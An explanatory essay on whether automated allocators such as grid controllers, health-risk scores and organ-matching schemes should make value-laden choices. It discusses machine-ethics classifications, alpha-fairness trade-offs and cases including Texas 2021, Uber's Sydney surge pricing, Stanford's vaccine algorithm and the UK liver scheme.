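# Ethically Sensitive Automated Control Systems, and Whether Machines Should Make Value-Laden Choices

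## What is a value-laden choice in an automated control system?

An automated control system measures some part of the world, computes a response and carries it out without a person's order. Examples include thermostats, autopilots and electricity grid controllers. Some of these systems, called allocators, also divide limited resources, such as electricity in a shortage, donated organs or hours of home care, and so determine which of the people who want them go without. Philosophers and engineers have argued since at least the 1970s over whether allocators should take moral considerations into account, and whether they should make these choices at all.

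Suppose a small town is drawing 100 megawatts of electricity on a January evening when a generator fails, leaving only 90. The automated controller must quickly disconnect 10 megawatts of demand, or the whole network may collapse. Two districts draw 10 megawatts each. Northside has 9,000 homes, most with stoves and gas fires that work without mains power. Southside has 4,000 homes, nearly all with electric heating, and many of the tenants are old.

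The controller first uses meters to measure the load on each line and finds that the total exceeds the supply by 10 megawatts. It then rules out every allocation that breaks a constraint, a condition that an allocation must always meet. For instance, demand may not exceed supply, and the hospital's line must stay live. Among the remaining allocations, it looks for the one that scores best on its objective function, the quantity that the designers built the system to minimize or maximize. Suppose that quantity is the amount of electricity that customers want but do not get. Cutting off Northside then scores exactly the same as cutting off Southside, so the controller uses a priority rule, a list that gives the order in which lines lose power. Finally, it opens a switch to cut power to one district.

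Engineers sometimes loosen a constraint, although a constraint in the strict sense is a limit that a system may never violate. Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006), in *Why Machine Ethics?*, distinguished these hard constraints from soft ones, which a system may stretch in pursuit of other goals. They compared this distinction to the one ethicists draw between absolute duties and prima facie duties, which a weightier duty can override.

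A choice is value-laden when the facts do not settle it, because it depends on whose interests count and for how much. For example, a controller may have to cut power to either Southside, which has 4,000 homes, or Northside, which has 9,000. Better instruments would show more accurately how much power is left, which homes have electric heating and how soon the generator will restart, but they would not help decide who should lose power. Given the same meter readings, a controller designed to minimise the number of homes cut off would choose Southside and leave old people in the cold, while one designed to minimise the danger from cold would choose Northside.

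Values also affect questions that look purely factual. In *Is there an ethics of algorithms?*, Kraemer, van Overveld and Peterson discuss software that analyses medical images and classes cells as diseased or healthy. Somebody has to set the threshold between the two, and the right threshold depends partly on whether the designer would rather miss a diseased cell or raise a false alarm. Two people with the same images but different values could rationally build the program differently. The town's controller has similar thresholds. If three-year-old records list a breathing machine at an address, somebody has to decide how much evidence the controller needs before it spares that street. Even the figure for the remaining power includes a safety margin that somebody chose.

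### Blindness and sensitivity

As it stands, the controller is ethically blind, meaning that nothing in its decision procedure represents a moral consideration. It represents megawatts and switches, but not cold, age or illness. The term comes from *Moral machines* (Wallach and Allen, 2009), which applied it to the autonomous systems of the day because their decision-making involved no explicit moral reasoning. An ethically blind system can still reflect somebody's values. The hospital keeps its power because a designer thought that hospitals matter. But the controller represents this judgment only as a switch that it may not open, so it would protect an empty hospital just as it would a full one.

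Ethical sensitivity is the capacity to detect the morally relevant features of a case and respond to them suitably. Allen (2011) began *The Future of Moral Machines* by remarking that machines able to follow moral principles seemed a remote prospect. In the discussion that followed the essay, the philosopher Jonathan Dancy objected that people instead need a machine that selects the option a wise or virtuous person would select, and he held that wise people do not choose by following rules. He gave the example of negligence. No general criteria determine whether a piece of behaviour was negligent, yet people who are competent with the concept can tell, case by case. Dancy asked only that the machine pick the fitting option, not that it also have a virtuous person's regrets about the duties she had to leave undone.

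Allen conceded a good deal. He suggested that ethical theories serve as rules of thumb, pointing to features, such as overall welfare, that mattered in one case and might matter in the next. But he rejected the idea that engineers should stop trying to build subtle judgement into machines. Dancy replied that he had never said they should. He thought that nobody knew how to make a machine follow moral principles in the right way, which is a different task from building in subtle judgement.

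For an allocator, much of this disagreement becomes a measurement problem. A two-hour cut at noon in May is a nuisance in Southside. The same cut on a January night could kill someone, and so could the one in May if a tenant depends on a ventilator. Dancy observes that small differences between situations can call for very different responses. For the engineer, this means the controller has to detect each of those differences.

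An artificial moral agent is a machine that assesses moral considerations itself, without a person's input at that moment. Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser coined the term in 2000. They set aside whether a machine can be genuinely ethical and wanted only machines that act as if they were moral agents. They disagreed among themselves about whether a computer with the right program could have a mind.

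### Two ways to classify the controller

The philosopher James Moor introduced a much-cited classification of four kinds of ethical agent in *The Nature, Importance, and Difficulty of Machine Ethics* (2006), and restated it with everyday examples in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009). An ethical-impact agent is any machine whose actions have ethical consequences, whether or not anyone intended them. Examples are a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time and the robot camel jockeys of Qatar, which reduced the need to exploit children as riders. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, typically for safety or security. A cash machine, for example, has to pay out the right sum, and an airliner has devices that warn the pilot when the ground is near. An explicit ethical agent can identify and process ethical information in a variety of situations,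 and can work out a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. A full ethical agent can do this too, and has consciousness, intentionality and free will, as a normal adult human does.

Moor thought engineers should aim for explicit agents, since full agents might never exist and stopping at implicit ones meant being "content with too little".

Wallach and Allen used a sliding scale with two dimensions, autonomy and ethical sensitivity. In Yale Scientific magazine's explanation, a hammer has neither, while a thermostat is sensitive to temperature and has the autonomy to turn on a furnace. Temperature is hardly a moral matter in itself, but it can become one in cold weather. Operational morality, low on the scale, is moral behaviour that the designers fixed in advance. Functional morality, higher up, is a system's own capacity to assess and respond to moral considerations. The term does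 not imply that the system is conscious. The distinction matters in practice because, as Wallach pointed out in *The Challenge of Moral Machines*, designers can foresee every situation only for simple applications, where they can program a suitable response to each. A machine likely to meet situations its designers could not foresee needs its own way to evaluate possible actions. When the Yale Scientific article appeared, the most advanced machines had only operational morality.

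The town's controller can fall anywhere on either scheme, depending on how its designers build it.

| What the controller does | Class of ethical agent | Kind of morality |
|---|---|---|
| Opens switches in a fixed order until demand fits supply | Ethical-impact | None, unless the designers chose the order on moral grounds |
| Does the same, but cannot disconnect the hospital | Implicit | Operational |
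| Weighs cold, illness and numbers case by case, and resolves conflicts among them | Explicit | Functional |
| Does all this with consciousness, intentionality and free will | Full | Full moral agency, beyond functional morality |

Real designs will not always fit a row. Suppose the designers give each home ten points for medical equipment and three for electric heating, and the controller spares the district with the higher total. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, a survey of the field, count a machine as explicit if its programming or reasoning directly contains normative premises, which this one does. By Moor's own wording it probably isn't explicit, because the designers, not the controller, resolved the conflict between principles when they chose the point values. Tolmeijer and colleagues also complain that Moor never says what a moral agent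 is, and that one could debate whether an autopilot is an agent at all; they prefer the term "ethical machines". The complaint seems fair, but for allocators both schemes draw an important distinction between value judgements that designers make beforehand and those the machine makes during the shortage.

### The field of machine ethics

Machine ethics studies how, and whether, to build moral decision-making into machines. The field owes its name to the science writer Waldrop (1987), whose *A Question of Responsibility* starts from Isaac Asimov's stories. In them, every robot's brain carries three laws, in order of priority: do not harm humans or let them come to harm, obey humans, and protect yourself. Waldrop argued that intelligent machines will embody values and assumptions whether or not their programmers intend it, so people should think about those values explicitly, and perhaps need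 "a theory and practice of machine ethics".

The subject nonetheless remained largely science fiction until the 2000s. In 2005 the American Association for Artificial Intelligence held a symposium on it, and the list of nineteen papers (AAAI, 2005) shows how unsettled the field was. One paper proposed a mobile robot that runs on utilitarian principles, another proposed mechanising deontic logic (the formal logic of obligation and permission), and a third offered a critical view of the comparison between machine ethics and human ethics.

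According to Wikipedia's *Machine ethics* article, Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson edited a special issue of *IEEE Intelligent Systems* in 2006. In that issue, Allen and colleagues described the driverless trains of London, Paris and Copenhagen as "ethically oblivious". They imagined a runaway train that could take either of two tracks, one with five workers on it and the other with a child, and asked whether we would want the system to take that into account. Their more everyday example came from Allen's own travels. He drove from Texas to California without using a particular credit card, and when he tried to buy fuel with it, the company's computer had flagged the account as suspicious. A human agent heard his explanation by telephone and removed the flag. They conceded that a tank of fuel has little moral importance, but said an automated medical system might one day refuse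 somebody a life-saving operation.

They also explained why better-informed engineers would not be enough. Hundreds of people contribute to a modern machine, different teams build different modules, and no single person may be able to understand how the finished system will respond to new inputs. Anderson and Anderson (2007), in *Machine Ethics*, warned of serious repercussions if people neglected the ethical side of machine behavior. Wallach and Allen's first book together on the subject, *Moral Machines*, followed in 2009, and Cambridge University Press published the Andersons' collection of essays in 2011. By 2020, Tolmeijer and colleagues had found 49 papers that described 48 ethical machines in enough detail to build them.

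Much of this early writing is about runaway trains and robot nurses, but it also touches on electricity supply. When Wallach asked in 2009 where computer systems were most likely to harm a number of people in the present day, he named power grids first, ahead of financial networks and lethal weapons. He gave the point one sentence and no evidence, so it amounts to an informed guess.

### Three positions

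If a controller's design contains value judgements, someone or something has to make them. Peterson, one of the three who made the argument about diseased cells, listed five candidates in a talk: users, software designers, regulators, market forces and the machine itself. He proposed treating like cases alike, by settling each judgement the way people settle it in the most similar case without an algorithm. In the town, the decision would then belong to whoever drew up the list of cuts when operators threw the switches by hand. Others have wanted a more general answer, and the dispute has narrowed to three positions.

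One approach is to build ethical sensitivity into the machine. Wallach and his colleagues favored this, mainly because autonomous machines will face situations that nobody planned for. Under this approach, the controller should identify who would lose heating and weigh the harm to them against the harm of cutting power to 5,000 additional homes instead.

A more modest approach is to make the machine safe and limit where it operates. *The Conscience Of The Machine*, which introduced a 2009 issue of Philosophy Now on the subject, predicted that for the foreseeable future machine morality would mainly be about safe systems whose actions reflect human values. One can accept this without wanting a machine to weigh competing values. The town's controller would protect the hospital, limit every cut to two hours, rotate the cuts among districts and operate only in the kinds of shortage its designers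 had tested it for. Some writers would go further and forbid a machine to act autonomously wherever people disagree about the right action. Tolmeijer and colleagues answer that a decision not to act also has a moral dimension. The shortage example supports this, because a controller that cannot choose between Northside and Southside may lose the whole network, including the hospital's supply.

The remaining position, a long-standing one, reserves value-laden choices for people. In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, Moor (1979) considered and rejected several broad prohibitions, including a ban on any decision that humans cannot override. He thought there would be a good moral argument for removing the override if computers drove cars far more safely than people did and accidents soared whenever people took over. He concluded that computers should never decide what our basic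 goals and values are or which of them come first, because we judge everything else by those norms. To show how people blur this distinction, he described a company announcing that the computer has decided on a 20% layoff. People chose the layoff and the seniority rule, and the computer only worked out which 20% of the employees had the least seniority.

The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, whom Moor quotes at length, was much stricter. He argued that nobody should give computers the work of judges or psychiatrists, even if the machines sometimes reached correct decisions, because they would reach them on grounds that no person should accept. *Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents* calls for dividing tasks well between people and machines and assigning responsibilities to the people who operate the system.

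Thirty years after his first paper, Moor suggested that a robot might have handled aid and triage after Hurricane Katrina more competently and fairly than the officials did, but he still insisted that competence alone does not entitle a machine to decide. These views are compatible if people set the priorities and the machine applies them, but the priorities have to be specific. Moor's examples of basic values are human life and happiness, the reduction of suffering, and the search for truth. Presumably nobody in the town opposes any of these, but residents would argue about whether 4,000 cold homes outweigh 9,000 dark ones. A rule that keeps machines from choosing our ultimate values does not establish who should decide that question. If people are to decide it, they will have to do so before the generator fails.

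## Can an automated allocator be neutral about values?

If the controller could simply be efficient, getting as much as possible out of the limited supply and leaving fairness to politicians, the argument over cold homes and dark ones would disappear. Nobody would need to make a value-laden choice before the generator fails.

"Efficient" has two meanings. Economists call an allocation efficient when nobody could gain without somebody else losing. Few people would object to that standard, because it only forbids waste, but it rarely singles out one allocation. If an allocator has ten units of a resource to divide between two people, A and B, who would each happily take all ten, every division that uses up the ten units is efficient in this sense, including the one that leaves B with nothing. People who design allocators usually mean something stronger, the largest total benefit. That standard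 generally does single out one allocation, but only by treating any loss to B as acceptable if A gains more, and people disagree about whether it is.

Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2012), in *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off*, complained that managers often choose an objective function ad hoc, although everything else depends on it. One of their examples is donated organs. Maximising the quality-adjusted years of life that transplants add is a natural objective and hard to argue against, yet it may disadvantage whole groups of patients because of their age or physiology. They describe the plain sum of benefits as "neutral toward inequity", which is accurate in the sense that the sum is the same whether the benefits are spread widely or go to one person. But people who think the spread matters are unlikely to call it neutral.

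### One formula, several answers

Network engineers ran into this problem when they had to divide the capacity of shared data links among users. The mathematician Frank Kelly proposed a rule called proportional fairness. Mo and Walrand (2000), in *Fair End-to-End Window-Based Congestion Control*, then put it into a family of rules that differ only in one number, alpha (α). In the version that Bertsimas and colleagues use, the allocator picks the feasible allocation with the largest value of W:

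W = Σ uⱼ^(1−α) / (1−α), or, when α = 1, W = Σ log uⱼ

Here uⱼ is the benefit that person j receives, and Σ means adding up over everyone. The designer chooses α, which can be zero or any positive number. The logarithm covers α = 1, where the first expression would divide by zero. Dividing by 1−α ensures that each person's term increases with their benefit. When α is above 1, uⱼ^(1−α) shrinks as the benefit grows, and dividing by a negative number reverses that.

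The parameter α determines how much W rises when someone receives a little more benefit. For a person who already has a benefit of u, the rise is proportional to u^(−α). When α is 0, a small addition raises W by the same amount whoever receives it, and W is the total benefit. For a person with half the benefit of another, the same addition raises W twice as much when α is 1 and four times as much when α is 2. As α grows without limit, the allocation approaches the max-min rule, which makes the worst-off person as well off as possible.

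Now suppose that A gains 2 from each of the ten units and B gains 1. If α is above zero, W is highest when A's benefit divided by B's equals 2^(1/α). If α is 0, each unit adds more to the total benefit when A has it, so A gets everything.

| α | Units to A and B | Benefits to A and B | Total benefit | Price of fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (largest total) | 10 and 0 | 20 and 0 | 20 | 0% |
| 1 (proportional fairness) | 5 and 5 | 10 and 5 | 15 | 25% |
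| 2 | 4.1 and 5.9 | 8.3 and 5.9 | 14.1 | 29% |
| Towards infinity (max-min) | 3.3 and 6.7 | 6.7 and 6.7 | 13.3 | 33% |

The price of fairness is the fraction by which an allocation's total falls short of the largest possible total. Under proportional fairness, for example, the total falls from 20 to 15, a loss of a quarter.

A's gain per unit, B's gain per unit and the ten units they share are the same in every row. The rows differ only in how much extra weight goes to whoever has less. Bertsimas and colleagues call α the inequality aversion parameter and treat it as a measure of the designer's attitude.

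Of the rules in the table, proportional fairness has the best claim to being neutral. Kelly defined it by percentages: an allocation qualifies if no alternative would make the percentage gains add up to more than the percentage losses. When A's benefit is 10 and B's is 5, moving one unit from B to A raises A's benefit by 20% and lowers B's by 20%, so there is no net gain. Starting from the max-min division, the same move raises A's benefit by 30% and lowers B's by only 15%, so the max-min division fails the test. The mathematician John Nash arrived at the same rule in 1950 as a solution to bargaining problems, and *Fairness and stability of end-to-end congestion control* describes two broad classes of internet control algorithm that both settle at a proportionally fair division.

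The rule also lets the designer avoid comparing A's benefits with B's. Multiplying all of A's benefits by a hundred leaves the division at five units each, because percentages do not change. But this also means the rule is not neutral, since ignoring how much people stand to gain is as much a value judgement as counting it. If a unit of electricity kept A alive and only lit B's porch, they would still get five units each.

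The max-min rule has the opposite weakness. If B gained only 0.01 per unit instead of 1, the rule would give B about 9.95 of the ten units and leave each person with a benefit of about 0.1, even though giving all ten units to A would produce a benefit of 20. Someone could prefer the largest total in that case without being callous.

Network engineers acknowledge that they disagree about what is fair. Mo and Walrand consider two links in a row, each with a capacity of 1. One user sends data across both links, and each link also carries data from one other user. The max-min rule gives every user a half. Proportional fairness gives the long-distance user a third and the others two thirds each, while maximising total traffic gives the long-distance user nothing. Mo and Walrand say the fair answer is controversial because equal rates treat the users alike but let the long-distance user take up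 twice as much of the network as either of the others.

A designer can't avoid the issue by leaving fairness out, either. Mo and Walrand simulated five connections sharing a bottleneck under TCP-Reno, a version of the internet's main traffic-control protocol. The fastest connection carried about three times as much data as the slowest. Under their own algorithm, designed for proportional fairness, the fastest carried about a quarter more than the slowest. TCP-Reno's designers presumably hadn't decided that one user deserved three times as much as another, but their protocol still gave users unequal shares.

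Their algorithm can also give each user a weight, which makes that user's share count for more. When they gave five connections weights from 2 to 18, a ninefold range, the amounts of data varied about eightfold. An electricity company could use the same mathematics to protect homes with breathing machines or to reward customers who pay extra.

### How much fairness can cost

A defender of efficiency might accept all this and reply that fairness is desirable but not essential. Fairness reduces the total by at most a third in the ten-unit example, but the reduction can be much larger with more people.

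Bertsimas and colleagues calculated how much of the largest possible total can be lost for any value of α. They first assumed that each person would gain the same amount from having the resource to themselves. In the worst case, the share that remains shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−α/(α+1)), where n is the number of people. For twenty people, their exact formula gives a maximum loss of about 60% under proportional fairness and 82% under the max-min rule.

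A line of ten data links, each with a capacity of 1, shows how such a figure arises. Ten users need one link each, and ten more need the whole line. Serving only the short-distance users gives a total of 10. Under the max-min rule, each link has to carry eleven users, so all twenty get one eleventh and the total falls by 82%, to about 1.8. Bertsimas and colleagues constructed cases of this type for a range of values and came within half a percentage point of the ceiling on average, which shows that losses close to the ceiling can occur.

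It rises further if some people could gain more than others. If A could get a benefit of 20 from the whole supply and B only 10, the adjusted formula limits the price of proportional fairness to 25%, which is the actual loss here. *The tight bound for the price of fairness* (2024) gives exact upper limits for proportional fairness and the max-min rule in unequal cases like this. A later version, *Tight bounds for the price of fairness* (2025), treats the size of this loss as essential information for anyone who must balance efficiency against fairness.

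These are worst cases, and a particular town or hospital may lose far less, but they do show that a designer who cares only about fairness can waste a great deal. The price of fairness is a one-sided measure, though, because it counts only losses from the largest total. One could also start from the max-min division and measure how much the worst-off person loses. In the ten-unit example, proportional fairness reduces B's benefit from 6.7 to 5, a loss of 25%, and maximising the total produces a loss of 100%. Bertsimas and colleagues calculate this loss too, and suggest that managers look at both measures before they choose α.

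Their paper also contains what seems to me the best argument for maximising the total.

If A can pay B, both can do better than they would under proportional fairness or the max-min rule. A takes all ten units, gains 20 and gives B something worth 8, which leaves A with 12 and B with 8. Bertsimas and colleagues accept that where such payments are possible, the total is the only sensible measure of efficiency. But many allocators work where such payments are impossible. Nobody can compensate a patient for the liver that went to someone else, or a Southside tenant who has died of cold. Even where money can change hands, somebody has to decide that A should pay 8 rather than 1.

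### What the allocator counts

The discussion so far has taken the benefits as given. In a real system, the designer has to decide what to measure, and this choice can matter more than α. If the allocator in the example counted units received instead of benefits, it would give A and B five units each at every α above zero. At α = 0, all divisions would score equally, so the allocator could not choose between them, just as the town's controller could not choose between two districts that each drew 10 megawatts.

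The best-known evidence comes from American health care. Many US health systems run programmes that give extra help to patients with complex needs, and because places are limited, they use software to score patients by risk. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used product in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. Outsiders can rarely see how such commercial software works, but the researchers had detailed data on a system in live use, so they could compare its scores with the patients' actual health.

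The software scored patients' risk by predicting what their care would cost, and its users took the score as a guide to how ill each patient was. Cost and illness usually rise together, since sick people need more treatment. But Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them than on equally ill White patients, and the software gave them lower risk scores. As a result, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score, with more signs of uncontrolled illness.

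The researchers then estimated what a corrected list would look like. According to NIHCM's *Research Insights*, a digest of health research, they replaced healthier patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients from below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. Judging need this way would have raised the share of Black patients among those getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%, with the same number of places.

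Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that the manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on more than 3.5 million patients. The manufacturer worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a mixture of cost and health, with health judged by the number of active chronic conditions. This reduced the bias by more than 80% on one measure. The researchers also offered free help to other organisations with similar software.

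This can partly be seen as an ordinary mistake. Everybody wanted to help the sickest patients, the designers picked a poor stand-in for sickness, and a better one largely fixed the problem. That is why the case is less controversial than the choice of α. But cost is a poor stand-in only if the purpose is to treat illness. An insurer that mainly wanted to avoid large bills would have good reason to predict cost, and might regard the original software as accurate. The new version also depends on a value judgment, since somebody had to decide how much cost and health should each count.

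Deleting sensitive information does not reliably make an allocator neutral. In *The long road to fairer algorithms*, Kusner and Loftus (2020) point out that the same history often shapes the remaining data. A record of previous offences, for instance, may reflect where the police used to patrol. Kusner and Loftus recommend modelling how each figure came about, such as how access to care affects cost, but they acknowledge that many such models can fit the same data, so the modeller also needs experiments and expert knowledge.

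Traffic routing, a more everyday case, raises the question of whose interests to count. New America's *The Moral Gray Space of AI Decisions* (2018) discusses Waze, a navigation app that by default sends drivers along the fastest route. Sometimes that route runs through quiet neighbourhoods whose streets were not built for heavy traffic. Drivers save time, but residents get the noise, and their children may be less safe playing outside. An objective function that contains only journey times leaves out the residents' losses entirely.

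Adding more considerations creates new disputes. If the app steered drivers away from areas with high recorded crime, it might protect some of them, but it would also take passing trade from shops in poor districts. The crime figures may also be high partly because the police patrol those districts more heavily. The essay does not measure these effects, so it cannot show how serious they are, but its argument makes it hard to name a route-planning rule that nobody could reasonably dispute.

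### The designer's choice

One can accept the mathematics and still argue that the machine has made no value-laden choice, just as a height marker at a fairground does not decide which children may ride. On this view, an allocator with α set to 2 only does arithmetic. People chose the 2, decided to predict cost, and left the residents of quiet streets out of the sum.

In *A Framework for Ethics in Cyber-Physical-Human Systems*, the control engineers Khargonekar and Sampath argue that individuals ultimately make the decisions that have ethical implications. They reject the idea that technology develops independently and then affects society, and they quote the historian David Noble, who traced the social effects of machinery to "the social choices that technology embodies".

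The reply seems right about who should answer for a fixed formula. It rules out the excuse that the computer decided, which Moor had already exposed with his example of the layoffs. But accepting it means giving up the claim that the allocator is neutral, because the reply only explains where the values came from.

It also makes the designers' choice sound more deliberate than it often is. Nobody needs to have decided that Black patients should be sicker than White patients before they got help. Chicago Booth quotes Obermeyer and colleagues as saying that the bias "can arise from reasonable choices". Designers may also disagree with one another. Khargonekar and Sampath cite a New York Times report on the Boeing 737 Max, an airliner that had two fatal crashes. An engineer complained internally that some colleagues had wanted to study an additional safety system, and that an executive had rejected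 the idea because of its potential cost and its effect on pilot training. If his account is correct, the executive made that choice rather than the engineers.

Choosing a formula is also different from choosing its result in each case. Suppose a designer sets α to 2, and A later finds a better use for the resource, so that each unit brings a benefit of 8 instead of 2. A's share then drops from 4.1 units to 2.6. The designer may endorse that result or be dismayed by it, but probably never considered it. The reply is weaker still for a system that learns its weights from examples, since no person has picked them.

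Even when designers choose knowingly, they may not be the right people to choose. New America describes technology developers as unwittingly making public policy. If a town council lists the districts to cut off, residents can read the list, object to it and vote the council out. They have no such power over an engineer who typed a 2 into a configuration file, and most of them will never know the number exists.

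## What has gone wrong when allocators ignored ethical considerations?

Residents usually learn that such a number exists only after an allocation has gone wrong. These failures have different causes, so not all of them show that allocators need ethical sensitivity. Some allocators lack a fact, some measure the wrong thing, some apply a value that people dispute, and some work well enough in ordinary cases but can't be corrected in unusual ones. A machine that could weigh moral considerations would help with some of these problems much more than with others.

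### Missing facts

The Texas power cuts of February 2021 resemble the town's shortage on a much larger scale. FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021) is the official report by the US energy regulator and the body that oversees North American grid reliability. It counts 1,045 generating units in Texas and nearby states that broke down, lost output or failed to start in the cold. ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, had an average of 34,000 megawatts of generation unavailable for more than two days, nearly half of its record winter demand.

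ERCOT ordered 20,000 megawatts of power cuts to keep the grid from collapsing, according to American City & County's *Federal report highlights Texas grid failures*, and the companies that run the lines carried them out. More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for as long as four days. At least 210 people died, most of them from causes connected to the outages, such as hypothermia and carbon monoxide poisoning. The weather also caused some of the outages by bringing down power lines.

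Many Texan power stations burn natural gas, and the plants that produce and process the gas need electricity. Line operators try not to disconnect customers they have listed as critical. But FERC's preliminary report, *February 2021 Cold Weather Grid Operations* (2021), found that most of the gas facilities surveyed were not on such a list and had no other protection. When operators disconnected some of them, gas production fell further, leaving power stations with less fuel and worsening the electricity shortage. Nobody knows how much difference this made, because the weather was also cutting power to gas facilities.

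People made most of these decisions. Control-room staff ordered the cuts, and others had drawn up the lists beforehand. The grid also has an automatic backup. When demand exceeds supply by so much that the generators slow down and the grid's frequency drops, relays disconnect certain lines without an order from anyone. This works only if those lines are still drawing power, so operators had to avoid them when making cuts by hand, which left fewer lines for rotating the outages. FERC and NERC describe both the difficulty of rotating outages and the risk of manual cuts overlapping with the automatic system.

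For this part of the disaster, a better list of gas plants to spare would have been enough. Ethical sensitivity would not have protected the gas supply, because weighing cold, age and illness would not have led a machine to spare an unlisted gas plant. Even a controller that only counted megawatts would have spared the plant if its model of the grid had shown which power stations depended on the gas.

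The four-day outages are a harder problem. Operators can set a limit on how long any home goes without power, but they may be unable to keep to it for everyone when the cuts are this large and few lines are available for rotation. A person or a machine then has to weigh a fourth day without heat in one district against a first hour in another, and allow for residents on ventilators. A system capable of that comparison might have saved lives, but it would also have needed records of who was at risk and switches that could cut off less than a whole line.

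On 15 December 2014, an armed man took hostages in a café in Sydney's business district, and people hurried to leave the area. Uber's software detected only that demand for cars exceeded supply, which automatically triggers "surge pricing", as Curran (2014) explained in *An Apology*, a statement on the company's behalf. CNN (2014) reported fares of four times the normal level, and International Business Times' *Uber apologises for surge pricing during Sydney siege* put the minimum fare at A$100. Uber switched to free rides out of the area the same day and promised refunds, according to NDTV's *Uber in Damage Control Mode After Hiking Prices Amid Sydney Siege* (2014). The refunds could not help anyone who had decided to walk because of the price.

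Uber's defence was that higher fares bring more drivers to where people need them. The argument has some force, because people did need more cars, and a rule that held down drivers' pay might have left more people stranded. But the higher fare also determined which passengers got the cars, in favour of those who could pay A$100. A company can attract drivers without favouring those passengers by paying drivers extra from its own funds and charging passengers the usual fare or nothing.

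The software raised the fares, but people at Uber left it running, and the company later called its failure to stop surge pricing immediately "the wrong decision". Fortune (2016) reported a similar dispute after an explosion in New York that year, when Uber again appeared to be refunding surge fares.

Of the five older cases, Sydney is probably the best argument for ethical sensitivity. A siege and a stadium concert can produce the same jump in demand but call for different responses, and designers cannot list every emergency in advance. A machine that used news reports to tell the two apart might have acted within minutes. But a simpler safeguard might have worked nearly as well. The designers could have capped fares at twice the normal level until a member of staff found out why demand was rising. Someone would have had to be on duty, but the software would not have needed to recognise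 a siege. The drawback is that the cap would cause a shortage of drivers on some ordinary busy nights.

### A poor proxy for risk

In December 2020, Stanford Medicine used an algorithm to choose which staff would get the 5,000 doses in its first round of COVID-19 vaccinations. New Hampshire Public Radio (2020) reported that only seven of more than 1,300 residents were on the list. Residents are doctors still in training, and many of Stanford's regularly treated COVID patients. In an angry letter to the hospital's leaders, the chief residents pointed out that some senior faculty had worked from home since March.

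Talking Points Memo's *Only Seven of Stanford’s First 5,000 Vaccines Were Designated for Medical Residents* reports that residents were told so few of them were chosen because they had no assigned "location" to enter into the calculation and because they were young. Work location is a reasonable proxy for exposure to the virus, and age is a good guide to how dangerous an infection would be, but the lack of a single location counted against residents. That same week, the hospital asked residents to volunteer for intensive-care shifts. According to one resident, a nurse in elective surgery, where patients had COVID tests before their operations, already had a place in the first wave.

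BigDATAwire's *Algorithm Gets the Blame for COVID-19 Vaccine Snafu* (2020) describes a video in which a Stanford director told protesters that the algorithm "clearly didn't work". This explanation leaves out the people who chose the inputs and those who accepted the list. Counting the chosen staff by occupation would have revealed the problem before the hospital announced the result. The hospital apologised, and within a week it had a new method that gave more weight to exposure in clinical settings, as The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine tosses original algorithm* (2020) reported.

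So the remedy was a better specification, much as it was for the health-care software that predicted cost instead of illness. Even a machine capable of moral reasoning would have misjudged the residents' risk if it had treated a blank location as a sign of low exposure, however carefully it weighed their interests.

Even with better data, someone would still have had to make a value-laden choice. Suppose a 64-year-old professor who works from home has a 1% chance of catching the virus before the next round of vaccines, and a 2% chance of dying if she does. A 29-year-old resident has a 20% chance of catching it and a 0.05% chance of dying if infected. Multiplying these gives the professor a 0.02% risk of death and the resident a 0.01% risk. With these invented numbers, an allocator designed to prevent deaths among staff would vaccinate the professor first, while one designed to prevent infections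 would choose the resident.

The case for the resident has to rest on something else, such as the patients he might infect, the shifts he would miss, or the idea that people who accept danger for the sake of others have a claim to protection. Stanford's leaders presumably accepted some such argument, since they apologised so quickly, but their first algorithm did not reflect it.

### A disputed value

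The British system for offering donated livers did much of what its designers wanted, but people still dispute whether it is fair. Before 2018, livers went to transplant centres by geographic zone, and each centre chose among its own patients by estimated need. In 2018, the National Liver Offering Scheme began ranking most patients nationally by how much they would benefit from a transplant. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, by Allen, Taylor and colleagues, describes the two statistical models used. One predicts how long a patient will survive on the waiting list, and the other predicts survival after a transplant. The Transplant Benefit Score is the difference between the two.

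The score counts survival only over the next five years, which matters a great deal to younger patients. The table uses invented figures and, for simplicity, treats each patient's lifespan as certain.

| | Patient aged 30 | Patient aged 62 |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life without a transplant | 3 | 1 |
| Years of life with a transplant | 30 | 12 |
| Gain over a lifetime | 27 | 11 |
| Gain within five years | 5 − 3 = 2 | 5 − 1 = 4 |

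The younger patient stands to gain 16 more years than the older one but gets half the score. The score doesn't count years lived after the fifth, so if both patients would live for five years with a transplant, the one who would die sooner without it comes first.

The UK's liver allocation scheme redirected livers from younger to older patients. AI Snake Oil's *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* calls the result a severe bias. It quotes Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, as saying that patients under 45 could not score high enough to get priority, however ill they were. *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and Harrison, 2023) had already argued in The Lancet for more transparency.

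Defenders of the scheme can point out that short-term deaths on the waiting list fell and that the death rate became equal across the age range. People who think fairness means an equal chance of surviving the wait could regard the old system as the biased one. People who want each liver to add as many years of life as possible, or who think everyone should have a chance to grow old, will conclude the opposite.

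If the purpose was to add as much life as possible, the five-year window is a poor proxy, and a longer one would be better. But predictions become less reliable the further ahead they reach. A lifetime count would also favour younger patients, and older patients could then object, as Bertsimas and colleagues anticipated, that maximising years of life disadvantages people because of their age. The software ranks patients using a window that people chose, and no window would satisfy everyone.

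An artificial moral agent would probably not have prevented this. It would have had to favour one side of the dispute, and the losing side would have had the same grievance with less idea whom to blame. An appeal could help a patient whose score was implausible for medical reasons. It could do little about a ranking that puts young people in general too low, because their cases are not exceptions, and every liver that goes to a successful appellant is one that another patient does not get. The scheme needed an open debate about the window before it began, with figures showing who would gain and lose at five, ten and twenty years.

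### No route for exceptions

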